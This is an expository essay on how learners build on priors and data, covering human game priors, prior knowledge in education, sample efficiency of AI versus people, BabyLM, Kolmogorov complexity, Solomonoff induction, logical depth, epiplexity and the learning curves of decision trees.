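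The objection is right that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, but evidence never settles a generalisation. The child needs an inductive bias against numbers that loop. If a general preference for simple patterns is enough, Carey's account still holds with a modest seed. If the bias has to be specific to number, a good part of the concept was there from the start, much as AM's discovery of arithmetic depended partly on the bags it began with. Rips and his colleagues show that bootstrapping needs such a bias, but they don't show which kind children have.

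### What earlier knowledge is worth in a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much earlier knowledge helps people play a new game. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions that looked different, so that earlier knowledge no longer helped, but kept the same layout and shortest solution. They recruited 120 people for each version, told them only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, and let each person play only once.

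| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background that hides platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

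In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. The figure of 20 minutes may well be too low, because it leaves out people who quit.

On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 inputs and a learning program needed about 4 million. Changing the graphics roughly doubled the number people needed but made little difference to the program, which had no expectations about what the graphics meant. In further tests, the program learned more slowly only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, a part of the program's seed that applies the same visual features everywhere in an image.

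Hiding the visual cues removed only part of the human advantage. At about 3,000 inputs a minute, people's 20 minutes of play came to about 60,000 inputs, far below the program's 4 million, and their game was larger than the program could manage. They still had plenty of other knowledge, such as that things fall and that games have goals. When the researchers also turned gravity upside down and scrambled the keys, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

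The experiment doesn't show which of this knowledge the players were born with. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have some notion of an object at two months, start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, and can quickly recognise particular objects at 18 to 24 months. The earlier an ability appears, the worse players did without it. This pattern could be a coincidence, since there are so few abilities to compare. If it is real, it would be some evidence against endless compounding, because the knowledge that helps with the most tasks would come first and later knowledge would help with fewer.

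Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, a robot stood near a princess, with rewards hidden elsewhere. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Prior knowledge in education

One might expect a small early advantage in knowledge to grow over years of education. Psychologists call this a Matthew effect, after the biblical line about the rich getting richer. In *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in 493 studies with 126,050 participants. They analyzed final knowledge separately from knowledge gained.

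| What prior knowledge predicts | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final knowledge | 0.53 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | −0.06 | −0.15 to 0.03 |
| Gain in points | −0.26 | −0.37 to −0.15 |

People who knew more at the start usually knew more at the end, but they gained fewer points. Prior knowledge had on average almost no relation to gain as a share of the possible gain. Many earlier studies had treated the correlation between starting and final knowledge as evidence that prior knowledge helps people learn, but that correlation would be just as high if nobody had learned anything. *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning* (Brod, 2021) also distinguishes outcomes from gains.

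The negative figure for points is partly an artefact, because someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can gain at most ten points. Counting gains as a share of the possible gain corrects for this but may overcorrect, since it treats a rise from 80% to 90% as equal to one from 0% to 50%. Luck also affects the figure, because a pupil who guesses well on the first test will seem to know more at the start and to learn less afterwards.

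Even with perfect tests, these studies would be only indirect evidence about compounding. They compare different people who had the same lessons, which teachers normally pitch so that most of the class can follow. Compounding concerns what the same person could learn with and without the earlier knowledge. A pupil who knew no arithmetic would learn little from an algebra course, but such pupils rarely take one. Nine experiments came closer by first teaching some people extra background, for between five minutes and three hours. In these experiments, prior knowledge correlated with final knowledge at 0.39. None of them measured how much people gained, so the extra teaching may have raised final scores without helping people learn more from what followed.

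Results also vary widely around the average. Simonsmeier and colleagues estimate that the correlation between prior knowledge and relative gain in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.69 to 0.62. When lessons included written material, people who knew more tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.22. This may be because readers have to fill in what a text leaves out. But children who have mastered whole numbers often struggle with fractions, which look similar but follow different rules, so even Carey's successful bootstrap can make a later lesson harder. The Simonsmeier study is strong evidence against the idea that knowing more always makes learning faster, though knowledge may still compound where new material builds on the old.

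### The dispute over sample efficiency

Patel thinks people learn far more efficiently than today's AI. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. The largest language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even 10 trillion is 50,000 times the human figure. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel says self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's 16 earlier years count as training.

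The main objection is that these comparisons set an experienced person against a network that starts with random connections. The teenager already knows how objects move and roughly what other people will do, and the experiment by Dubey and colleagues suggests how much such knowledge helps. A fairer comparison would use a pretrained model, which can often pick up a new notation from one example or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once.

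Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies how the brain works, accepts that comparing driving lessons with a car company's data is unfair, but argues that people would still win a fair contest. Suppose a general learning algorithm spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then had 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes says that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, and that if one could, somebody would have built self-driving cars that way because it would be so much easier. That last inference is shaky, because the resulting network might be too large for a car's computer, and companies with plenty of data have little reason to use less of it. Still, anyone who thinks that prior experience explains the whole gap should be able to describe a system that would pass this test.

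The disagreement also depends on what evolution contributed. Patel argues that the genome is too small to store a trained network, so evolution probably supplied good settings and goals for the learning process. That is likely, but size is a poor measure of how useful a prior is. In the earlier circle example, one good feature replaced many examples, and a few megabytes of well-chosen biases could likewise reduce the data a learner needs by far more than a few megabytes.

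Sensory experience might close some of the gap. Patel estimates that counting everything people see and hear would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still well short of trillions. He also notes that people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent as anyone else. This makes it unlikely that intelligence depends on large amounts of visual or auditory data, although people may still need rich experience of some kind. Patel doesn't think model size explains the gap either, because he calculates that making a model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs by only about a factor of ten.

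Patel argues that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, even after a model's general training. If he is right, earlier learning helps models acquire the next skill much less than it helps people. But his evidence is mainly the size of the data industry and its job advertisements, and companies may buy many examples to make a model reliable at something it can already do fairly well. He also accepts that inefficient training can be worth the expense, because a company pays for it once and then uses the result in billions of sessions.

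### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge directly tests part of this dispute by asking researchers to train language models on no more text than a child might hear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) says that children need fewer than 100 million words to acquire language, while large models typically use 1,000 to 10,000 times more. The main track allows 100 million words, and a smaller one allows 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps these limits for the latest round and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

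Models can learn a lot of grammar from this much text. One common test presents pairs of nearly identical sentences and checks whether a model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. In the latest published results, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, in *BabyLM’s First Constructions*, found that such models even learn grammatical constructions that look the same on the surface as others. The models' understanding is weaker than their grammar. The entries scored below people on a set of tasks that includes answering questions about a passage, and a study in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* found that such models are worse than children at working out what a speaker means beyond the literal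 words.

In these contests, the most popular strategy was to arrange the training text in a helpful order, as a teacher would, but improving the seed through new network designs and training objectives worked better. Progress has not been steady. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry had a better overall average than the best model based on the previous year's winner.

The organisers also found that 100 million words were too few for a model to reliably learn new tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits this requires form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than ten times the number of words Patel's typical person meets by adulthood. The BabyLM models are small, and most of them learn from text alone, so a better design might need fewer words. For now, a child's share of words is enough to teach a network much of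 a language's grammar, but not the ability to learn its next task from a few examples.

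## Whether a learner can know more than its seed and data contain

The genome is too small to hold what an adult knows, so most of that knowledge must come from experience. Information theory supports a more general objection to bootstrapping, that a learner can never know more than its seed and data contain because processing data can't add information to it. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't account for the computation that learning requires.

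### The objection from information theory

The objection usually relies on Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity of about a million, because the shortest program has to contain the record. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program even ten bits shorter than the string. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin likens to moving the origin of a coordinate system (Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*).

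Suppose a program f turns x into f(x). One way to print f(x) is to print x and then run f on it, so

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a small constant for joining the two programs. For example, take a learner with a seed of one megabyte, or 8 million bits, and no data. It runs for a trillion steps and fills a terabyte of memory. Anyone could reproduce that terabyte from the seed and the number of steps, which takes about 40 bits to write down. The complexity of everything in the learner's memory is therefore barely above 8 million bits. If the learner also reads data, the total can rise by the complexity of the data and no more.

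Claude Shannon's theory, which measures information by probabilities instead of program lengths, has a similar result called the data processing inequality. If a photograph is the only evidence about a scene, processing the photograph cannot increase the information it carries about the scene.

This limits what a learner can find out about the world. A learner can't work out the population of a town from data that have no bearing on it, however long it thinks. But mathematicians start from a few pages of axioms and seem to learn a great deal. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds the puzzling case of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess from little more than the rules.

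### What short axioms cannot prove

Chaitin proved a mathematical counterpart to the objection. For any formal theory that can express statements about programs and proves only true statements, there is a number c such that the theory can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than c, even though all but finitely many strings do.

Suppose a theory could prove that some string has a complexity above a million bits. A program could then go through every possible proof in order, stop at the first one that shows this for any string, and print that string. The program needs only the axioms, a proof checker and the number one million, which might take 10,000 bits altogether. A 10,000-bit program would then print a string that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction, so the theory contains no such proof.

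*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates that the limit is below 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and programming language. A string of 200,000 coin tosses will almost certainly be above the limit, but standard set theory can't prove that it is.

*On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) shows that the limit in Chaitin's theorem doesn't measure a theory's strength. The limit depends on how one numbers the possible programs, and for any theory, some legitimate numbering makes it zero. Much weaker theories also have a limit of zero under that numbering. Chaitin was therefore mistaken to take the result to mean that a theorem can't contain more information than its axioms, which would imply that a learner with a short seed could prove only simple things.

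A simpler example leads to the same conclusion. Ordinary arithmetic proves "w = w" for every number w, including numbers far more complex than the axioms. A short program can list all the theorems, but specifying a particular one may take a great many bits. Chaitin's theorem limits what a theory can certify about complexity, but implies very little about how difficult or useful its other theorems can be. Chaitin came to think that Gödel's theorem, which is related to his own, was no obstacle to practical AI based on formal logic.

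### The best possible predictor

A similar limit applies to learning from data. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, devised an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program. The method keeps the programs whose output begins with the data so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. If a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program both fit the data but predict different next bits, the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much. This weighting is an inductive bias in favour of short explanations. The method is not computable, because no procedure can determine what every program will eventually print, but it shows what a learner could do with unlimited computation.

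In 1978 Solomonoff proved a bound on the method's errors. Suppose that some source produces a sequence of bits, possibly at random, and that the shortest program for its probabilities has K bits. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and true probabilities that the next bit is 1, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over an endless sequence, is at most

K · (ln 2) / 2

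apart from a constant that depends on the programming language. For K = 1,000 this is about 347. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) uses this form of the bound, while *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a total twice as large because it also counts the equal error in the probability of a 0.

The proof uses the fact that the source's own program is among those the method considers, with a weight of 2^(−K). The method therefore always gives the observed sequence at least 2^(−K) times its true probability. This means that compressing the sequence with the method's predictions takes at most K more bits than compressing it with knowledge of the source. By a standard inequality, an error of e in the probability of the next bit adds at least 2e²/ln 2 bits on average, so the squared errors can add up to at most K · (ln 2)/2.

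An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total squared error. With K = 1,000, the expected number of errors of 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700, however long the sequence runs. The average squared error is at most 0.00035 over the first million bits, and at most a thousandth of that over the first billion. The predictor's total possible improvement on this source is finite, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero, even with unlimited computation.

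The bound applies to one source, however, and a new source brings a new allowance of errors. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* describes the number of errors as being of the order of the source's complexity. Suppose a learner meets ten sources of 1,000 bits each. If they have nothing in common, their joint complexity is about 10,000 bits and the limit on the total error is about 3,466. If they share 800 bits of structure, the joint complexity is 800 + 10 × 200 = 2,800 bits and the limit is about 970. The first source accounts for 347 of that, and each later one adds only about 69. (These figures ignore the few bits needed to say when one source gives way to the next.)

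In this example, knowledge transfers but doesn't compound, because the saving comes only once and the learner then has the same amount to learn from each later source. For knowledge to compound, the part of each new source that the learner doesn't already know would have to keep shrinking. The theory neither requires this nor rules it out, because it depends on how the sources are related.

A learner with limited computation has to learn grammar, weather patterns and chess openings even if the laws of physics imply them all. If the world is a single source with a short program, perhaps made up of those laws, the total error of Solomonoff's predictor may be finite over everything it ever observes. But a real learner can't predict tomorrow's conversation by simulating every atom in the room. Finzi and colleagues grant that such a simulation might be a much simpler model of natural data than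 anything a network learns, but they expect it to need more computation than any physical observer could carry out.

### What the measure leaves out

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long a program runs. Chaitin gives an extreme example. Suppose someone learns how many of the programs shorter than N bits eventually stop, a number that fits in N bits. They could run all these programs side by side until that many had stopped, and would then know that the rest never will. A short program can search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and it stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A few thousand bits would therefore be enough to settle this conjecture and every other one that a short program could refute by finding a counterexample. But the waiting time grows faster with N than any computable function, so someone with only the number couldn't work out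 the answers in practice, even though the answers add almost no information to it by the usual measure.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of this missing work. He first defined it as the running time of the shortest program that produces a string, but *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes his later versions, which also allow slightly longer programs. This matters because a slightly longer program may run faster. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) proves that allowing a single extra bit can sometimes reduce the depth enormously.

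For example, suppose a list contains a million chess positions, generated by a fixed rule, and a perfect move for each. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program can find perfect moves by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. A program that already contained the list could print it at once, but would be far longer. The list is therefore deep, unless some program for perfect chess is both short and fast. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) points out that, in general, nobody can be sure that a string has no shorter program, because that program might take arbitrarily long to run.

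Simple strings and random strings are both shallow. A program can print a million zeros quickly, and the shortest program for a million coin tosses just copies them out. As *Organized Complexity* (2016) observes, any other random string would do just as well as the coin tosses. The tosses still have far higher Kolmogorov complexity than the list of chess moves, but the list is deeper.

Depth also follows a slow growth law. As *Feasible Depth* states it, no fast process can turn a shallow sequence into a deep one. A learner can therefore acquire deep results from a small seed, but only by doing a lot of computing or by getting the results from someone who has. Keeping the results saves the learner from repeating that work, and Sunehag's cumulative deepening relies on this saving. This largely answers the objection from information theory. The finished list of chess moves adds almost no information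 to the rules, but it greatly helps a player who has three minutes per move.

Depth is still a poor measure of knowledge, because the output of a long, pointless calculation can be as deep as a list of perfect chess moves. It is also uncomputable, so nobody can use it to compare the data that real networks learn from.

### Structure that a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that they can estimate, called epiplexity. It is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

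|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program, so it measures what the program can't predict. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and a million bits of entropy, while a million alternating zeros and ones have very little of either.

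Both quantities depend on the observer's computing power. Suppose a cryptographic generator stretches a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. Their Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 256 bits plus the length of the generator, because a short program that contains the key can run the generator and print them. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer who lacks the key and is limited to practical methods, the output has close to a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes the standard cryptographic conjecture that secure generators exist. In this sense, a fixed computation can create information, though here it creates only noise. A learner also needs computation to produce structure.

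The theory guarantees much less about structure. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a similar assumption, that for some data the epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits of data, that lower bound is only about 20 bits, ignoring constants. The argument that computation can create a lot of learnable structure therefore rests mainly on their experiments.

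No one can search through all programs, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate how much the networks have learned. The simpler of their two methods uses the loss curve, which plots the average surprise per token during training. The estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The area is small both for data that a network learns immediately and for data from which it never learns anything. The researchers try networks of different sizes and use the one that gives the shortest total description within the computing budget.

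This method is convenient but not rigorous, and the area is not a guaranteed upper limit on the information in the network. In a stricter method, a second network learns from data that the first one generates, and the researchers add up the differences between the two networks' predictions. This takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order. Both measure a whole training run, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither naturally provides a signal that takes little compute and can steer a network from one batch of data to the next.

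### Three rules for a row of cells

The clearest experiments use elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, with values of 0 or 1, that all update together at each step. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so a table of eight bits defines the rule, and there are 256 possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues trained networks to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. For each of three rules, they estimated the structure in 100 million tokens of these answers.

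| Rule | What a cell does at each step | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Copies its left neighbour, or takes the opposite if it or its right neighbour was 1 | Did not improve | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Changes its value if either neighbour was 1 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

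Rule 15 is easy because each step only shifts the row one place and flips every value. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the answer is the original row shifted by 48 places. Rule 30 mixes the cells so thoroughly that the networks could do no better than guess. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can learn how they behave. The three programs that generated the data differ by at most eight bits, so their Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same, but they differ in what a network with limited computation can learn from their output.

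In a second experiment with rule 54, now over 64 steps, some networks predicted the last row directly and others worked through it in 16 stages of four steps each. With little computation, direct prediction gave better results. Above a certain amount of computation, the staged networks suddenly overtook the direct ones, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the staged networks had probably learned the simple rule itself and were applying it repeatedly. A network with too little computation to do this needed to know more about patterns and collisions. Knowledge can therefore substitute for computation, and a learner with more computing power may need less knowledge. The researchers expect this reversal to be rare with natural data, where extra computation should normally reveal more structure.

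A learner may also need a skill that the process behind its data never used. In another experiment, a program generated a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to come next, given the current symbol. It gave the network part of the table, then 512 symbols generated from the full one. To predict them well, the network had to use the part it was given and estimate the rest from the symbols so far. The program never had to estimate anything because it had the full table. The networks' final losses matched the theoretical optimum for using the given entries and estimating the missing ones, and epiplexity was higher when the network was given part of the table than when it was given all or none of it.

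### Diminishing returns and usefulness

Epiplexity also shows diminishing returns. For a fixed dataset, its estimated value approaches a ceiling as the learner's computation increases. Finzi and colleagues combine their method with published learning curves and find that if the data-dependent part of the loss follows a power law with exponent b, the ceiling grows in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 1 − b. For language they use b = 0.285, so doubling the data raises the ceiling by about 64%. Their formula gives a ceiling of roughly 11 gigabytes for a trillion tokens of text, though the simple method behind it tends to overestimate.

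Under a power law with an exponent below 1, each token adds less structure than the one before, but the total grows without limit. This seems to conflict with Solomonoff's bound, under which the ideal predictor's total excess loss on a source of complexity K is at most K bits. Either the power law must eventually break down, or the networks will always learn less efficiently than the ideal predictor, or the source of human text has no finite description. We can't distinguish between these possibilities using today's curves.

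Epiplexity also measures how much structure a network extracts, regardless of whether that structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value doesn't guarantee better results on any given task. They found the most epiplexity in web text, less in records of chess games and the least in small images, where more than 99% of the information was random detail. This ranking fits the experience that training on text helps with a wider range of later tasks than training on images, but three kinds of data are too few to establish a general link between epiplexity and how widely training helps.

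They tested the link more directly by training networks on the same chess games in two formats. One format gave the moves first and then the final position, which is easy to compute from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to work out how the game could have got there. The second format had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, networks that had learned from it were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but only about as good as the others at finding the best move in chess puzzles.

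## Why decision trees gain less and less from more data

How much structure a learner extracts depends on its design as well as its computing power. A decision tree, for example, works with the features its designers supply, and each training example affects only part of the tree.

### How a tree divides its data

Suppose a bank has records of past loans and wants to predict which new borrowers will default. A tree-growing program tries many yes-or-no questions about single features, such as whether a borrower earns more than $30,000, and picks the one that best separates the defaulters from the rest. It then searches for the best next question within each of the two groups. A group becomes a leaf when nearly all its borrowers had the same outcome or when it is too small to divide. When a new borrower lands in a leaf, the tree predicts whatever most of the past borrowers there did. The method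 is greedy, meaning it picks the question that looks best at each step and never revisits that choice.

Each question in a decision tree divides the data, so later questions are learned from fewer examples. If a million examples split evenly every time, ten questions leave about 1,000 in each group and twenty leave about one. Doubling the data therefore allows only one more question on each path. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) observe that a typical node low in a tree uses a very small fraction of the training data, while units in a neural network do not have this restriction. They add that trees usually generalise less well than deep networks.

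A tree may also have to learn the same thing several times. Missed payments might predict default equally well for renters and homeowners. But if the first question separates renters from homeowners, the program has to learn the rule about missed payments once in each branch, with only part of the data.

### At least one example for every piece

Yoshua Bengio, Olivier Delalleau and Clarence Simard turned this into a theorem in *Decision Trees Do Not Generalize to New Variations* (2010). A tree makes the same prediction everywhere within a leaf, so its predictions form a set of constant pieces. Their lemma is that if a tree needs at least N pieces to get the error on some target down to a chosen level, a tree-growing program needs at least N training examples to reach that level.

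Each leaf needs at least one training example, because otherwise the program has nothing to base its prediction on. A tree grown from n examples therefore has at most n leaves, which is too few to reach the chosen error if n is less than N.

How much this matters depends on the target. A rule with a single income threshold needs only two pieces. Parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of d bits is odd or even, is the other extreme. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so if the path to a leaf skips even one bit, exactly half of the strings that reach the leaf are odd, and either prediction is wrong for half of them. A leaf can do better only if its path tests all d bits, and then it covers a single string.

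With n examples, at most n of the 2^d strings can have such a leaf. The tree gets half of the others wrong, so its error ε over all the strings is at least (1 − n/2^d)/2, which rearranges to

n ≥ 2^d(1 − 2ε)

For 20 bits and an error of 10%, n must be at least 838,861 of the 1,048,576 possible strings. A tree that just meets the bound works like a lookup table, correct on the strings it has stored and guessing on the remaining 20%. If the examples are drawn at random, with repeats, covering that many different strings takes about 1.7 million examples.

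A learner could instead assume from the start that the target is the parity of some subset of the bits. There are 2^20 subsets, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones. Each example also gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with 20 unknowns, one per bit. An unknown is 1 if its bit belongs to the subset and 0 if not. The learner can solve for the subset once it has 20 independent equations, which takes about 22 random examples on average.

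The same target takes one learner about 839,000 examples and another about 22, entirely because of their different inductive biases. The second learner would be useless on almost anything else, and a few wrong labels would make its equations inconsistent. The theorem shows that a tree can be trained on most of the cases and still learn nothing about the rest. Few practical problems look like a 20-bit parity, so it doesn't imply that trees do this badly on loans.

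### A small tree can be hard to grow

The usual greedy way of growing trees can fail even when the target needs only a few leaves. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, study targets that depend on a few of d binary features. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 and the target is the product of the first two, x₁x₂. Four leaves are enough, but neither feature is useful without the other, since the target averages zero whether x₁ is +1 or −1. The greedy algorithm therefore has no basis for choosing the two relevant features over the irrelevant ones, so it splits the data more or less at random.

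With 1,000 features and a million examples, each path through an evenly divided tree has about 20 questions. If the program picks the questions at random, only about 4% of paths include x₁ or x₂. On the other paths, the tree's predictions are still no better than chance. Tan and colleagues prove that the number of examples greedy trees need on such targets is exponential in d, and that the same limit applies to random forests, which average many trees.

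The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is much easier to learn, even though it involves three features. The first two each have a visible effect of their own, and x₃ has one once the tree has split the data on x₁ and x₂. Tan and colleagues show that for targets with this staircase structure, barring unlucky coincidences among the sizes of the effects, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of d. This is bootstrapping on a small scale, because the early questions make the later ones learnable. (Some neural networks also learn such functions in stages.) However, the tree still has to repeat the process in every branch.

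An exhaustive search for the best small tree would also need few examples to learn x₁x₂, but it takes far too much computation on large problems. Greedy search takes less computation but needs more examples on these targets.

### The curse of dimensionality

Most practical targets are smoother than parity, in that similar inputs usually have similar answers. But the number of pieces can still grow very quickly with the number of features. Suppose a target depends on d features, each between 0 and 1, and never changes faster than a fixed rate. Dividing each feature's range into k equal intervals gives k^d cells. With ten intervals, two features give 100 cells and ten features give 10 billion.

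A learner that predicts the average in each cell makes two kinds of error. The target varies within a cell, which contributes a squared error of about 1/k². Each cell also holds only about n/k^d noisy examples, which contributes about k^d/n. More cells reduce the first error and increase the second. The best compromise is a k of about n^(1/(d+2)), where both are about

n^(−2/(d+2))

The statistician Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can improve on this rate for all such targets. If the target has s well-behaved derivatives, the best possible rate is faster, n^(−2s/(2s+d)), but a tree with constant leaves can't in general use the extra smoothness.

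| Number of features d | Exponent for the squared error | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 20 | 0.09 | 2,048 times |
| 100 | 0.02 | about 2 million billion times |

This is the curse of dimensionality, and deep networks are subject to it too. Any learner that does better in 100 dimensions must be relying on some further regularity. For example, only three of the features may matter, the target may be a sum of simple effects, or the data may occupy a small part of the space. A tree can exploit the first regularity if each relevant feature has a visible effect, because it can ignore the irrelevant ones.

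### What the measured curves look like

These theorems concern worst cases. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also been measuring how trees perform on ordinary data, mostly using C4.5, a tree-growing program by Ross Quinlan. *Overpruning Large Decision Trees* (Catlett, 1991) compared trees grown on full training sets of 3,000 or 5,000 examples with trees grown on half as many. Doubling the data reduced the error on all ten problems, by 4% to 38% of its previous value. For one thyroid disorder, the error fell from 1.29% to 1.08%, a cut of 16%, which is what a power law with an exponent of 0.25 and no floor would give.

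Catlett also asked why the larger training sets helped. He grew one tree on a tenth of the data and another on all of it, then cut the second back to the size of the first. The second was still more accurate on nine of the ten problems, so more data had improved the choice of questions as well as allowing extra leaves. The question at the top of the tree is chosen using all the training examples, while each leaf's prediction is based only on the examples that reach it.

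Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, fitted power laws to C4.5's learning curves on a widely used collection of datasets. They proposed extending the fitted curve to estimate how much data would be needed to reach an acceptable error, and whether collecting it was worth the cost. These results suggest that the gains from more data diminish in the same general form for decision trees as for many other learners.

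In *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, Oates and Jensen (1997) tested five methods of pruning (cutting back branches that probably fit noise) on 19 datasets. Tree size often grew in proportion to the amount of training data even when accuracy did not significantly improve. Randomly discarding training examples often produced a much smaller tree that was just as accurate.

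*Building simple models* (1997) attributes the useless growth to the program not accounting for how many subtrees it compares. If a program tries 100 worthless questions and each has a 5% chance of looking useful by luck, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. More data gives the program more places to make that mistake. A better stopping rule could therefore avoid part of the problem.

On larger datasets, decision trees do not level off early. In *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) drew learning curves for 36 two-class problems, with training sets of up to 1.2 million examples. They compared C4.5 trees, including averages of several trees, with logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight. The curves crossed on 15 datasets. On 11 of those, logistic regression did as well or better with little data, but trees did better at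 the largest training sizes.

Logistic regression has a fixed number of weights, so once it has estimated them accurately, more examples can't help. Its learning curve had flattened, or was about to, on virtually every dataset. A decision tree, by contrast, can add leaves indefinitely. On a set of patent records, the trees needed more than 100,000 examples to overtake logistic regression, and they were still improving at the largest sample size.

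Which method was more accurate depended heavily on noise. When at least one method ranked the two classes well, trees trained on the full dataset were more accurate than logistic regression on all but two datasets. When the classes were hard to separate, logistic regression usually did better, because the tree's extensive search picked up noise. Perlich and colleagues also combined the two methods on housing data by giving the tree the logistic regression's prediction as an extra feature. The combination matched the better method at each training size and clearly beat both near the point where their learning curves crossed.

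Perlich and colleagues explain their disagreement with Oates and Jensen partly by the definition of a plateau. Oates and Jensen counted a learning curve as flat once the remaining gain in accuracy was below about one per cent, but at 98% accuracy, one more percentage point removes half the errors. Trees gain less and less from more data, but on many real problems they keep improving for longer than a simpler learner does.

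### Forests and boosted trees

Bengio and his colleagues recommended forests, or even deeper designs, to avoid the limit described by their theorem. A forest averages many trees grown from different random samples of the data and features. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Suppose the target is the number of switches that are on, out of 20. A single tree needs 1,048,576 leaves, one for each combination, to predict it exactly, because a leaf that doesn't test every switch covers combinations with different counts. Boosting can do it with 20 trees that each split on one switch, for a total of 40 leaves. Every example helps to estimate the effect of every switch, and the result is correct even for combinations that never appeared in training. A single tree can't do this because it estimates each leaf only from the examples that fall in it.

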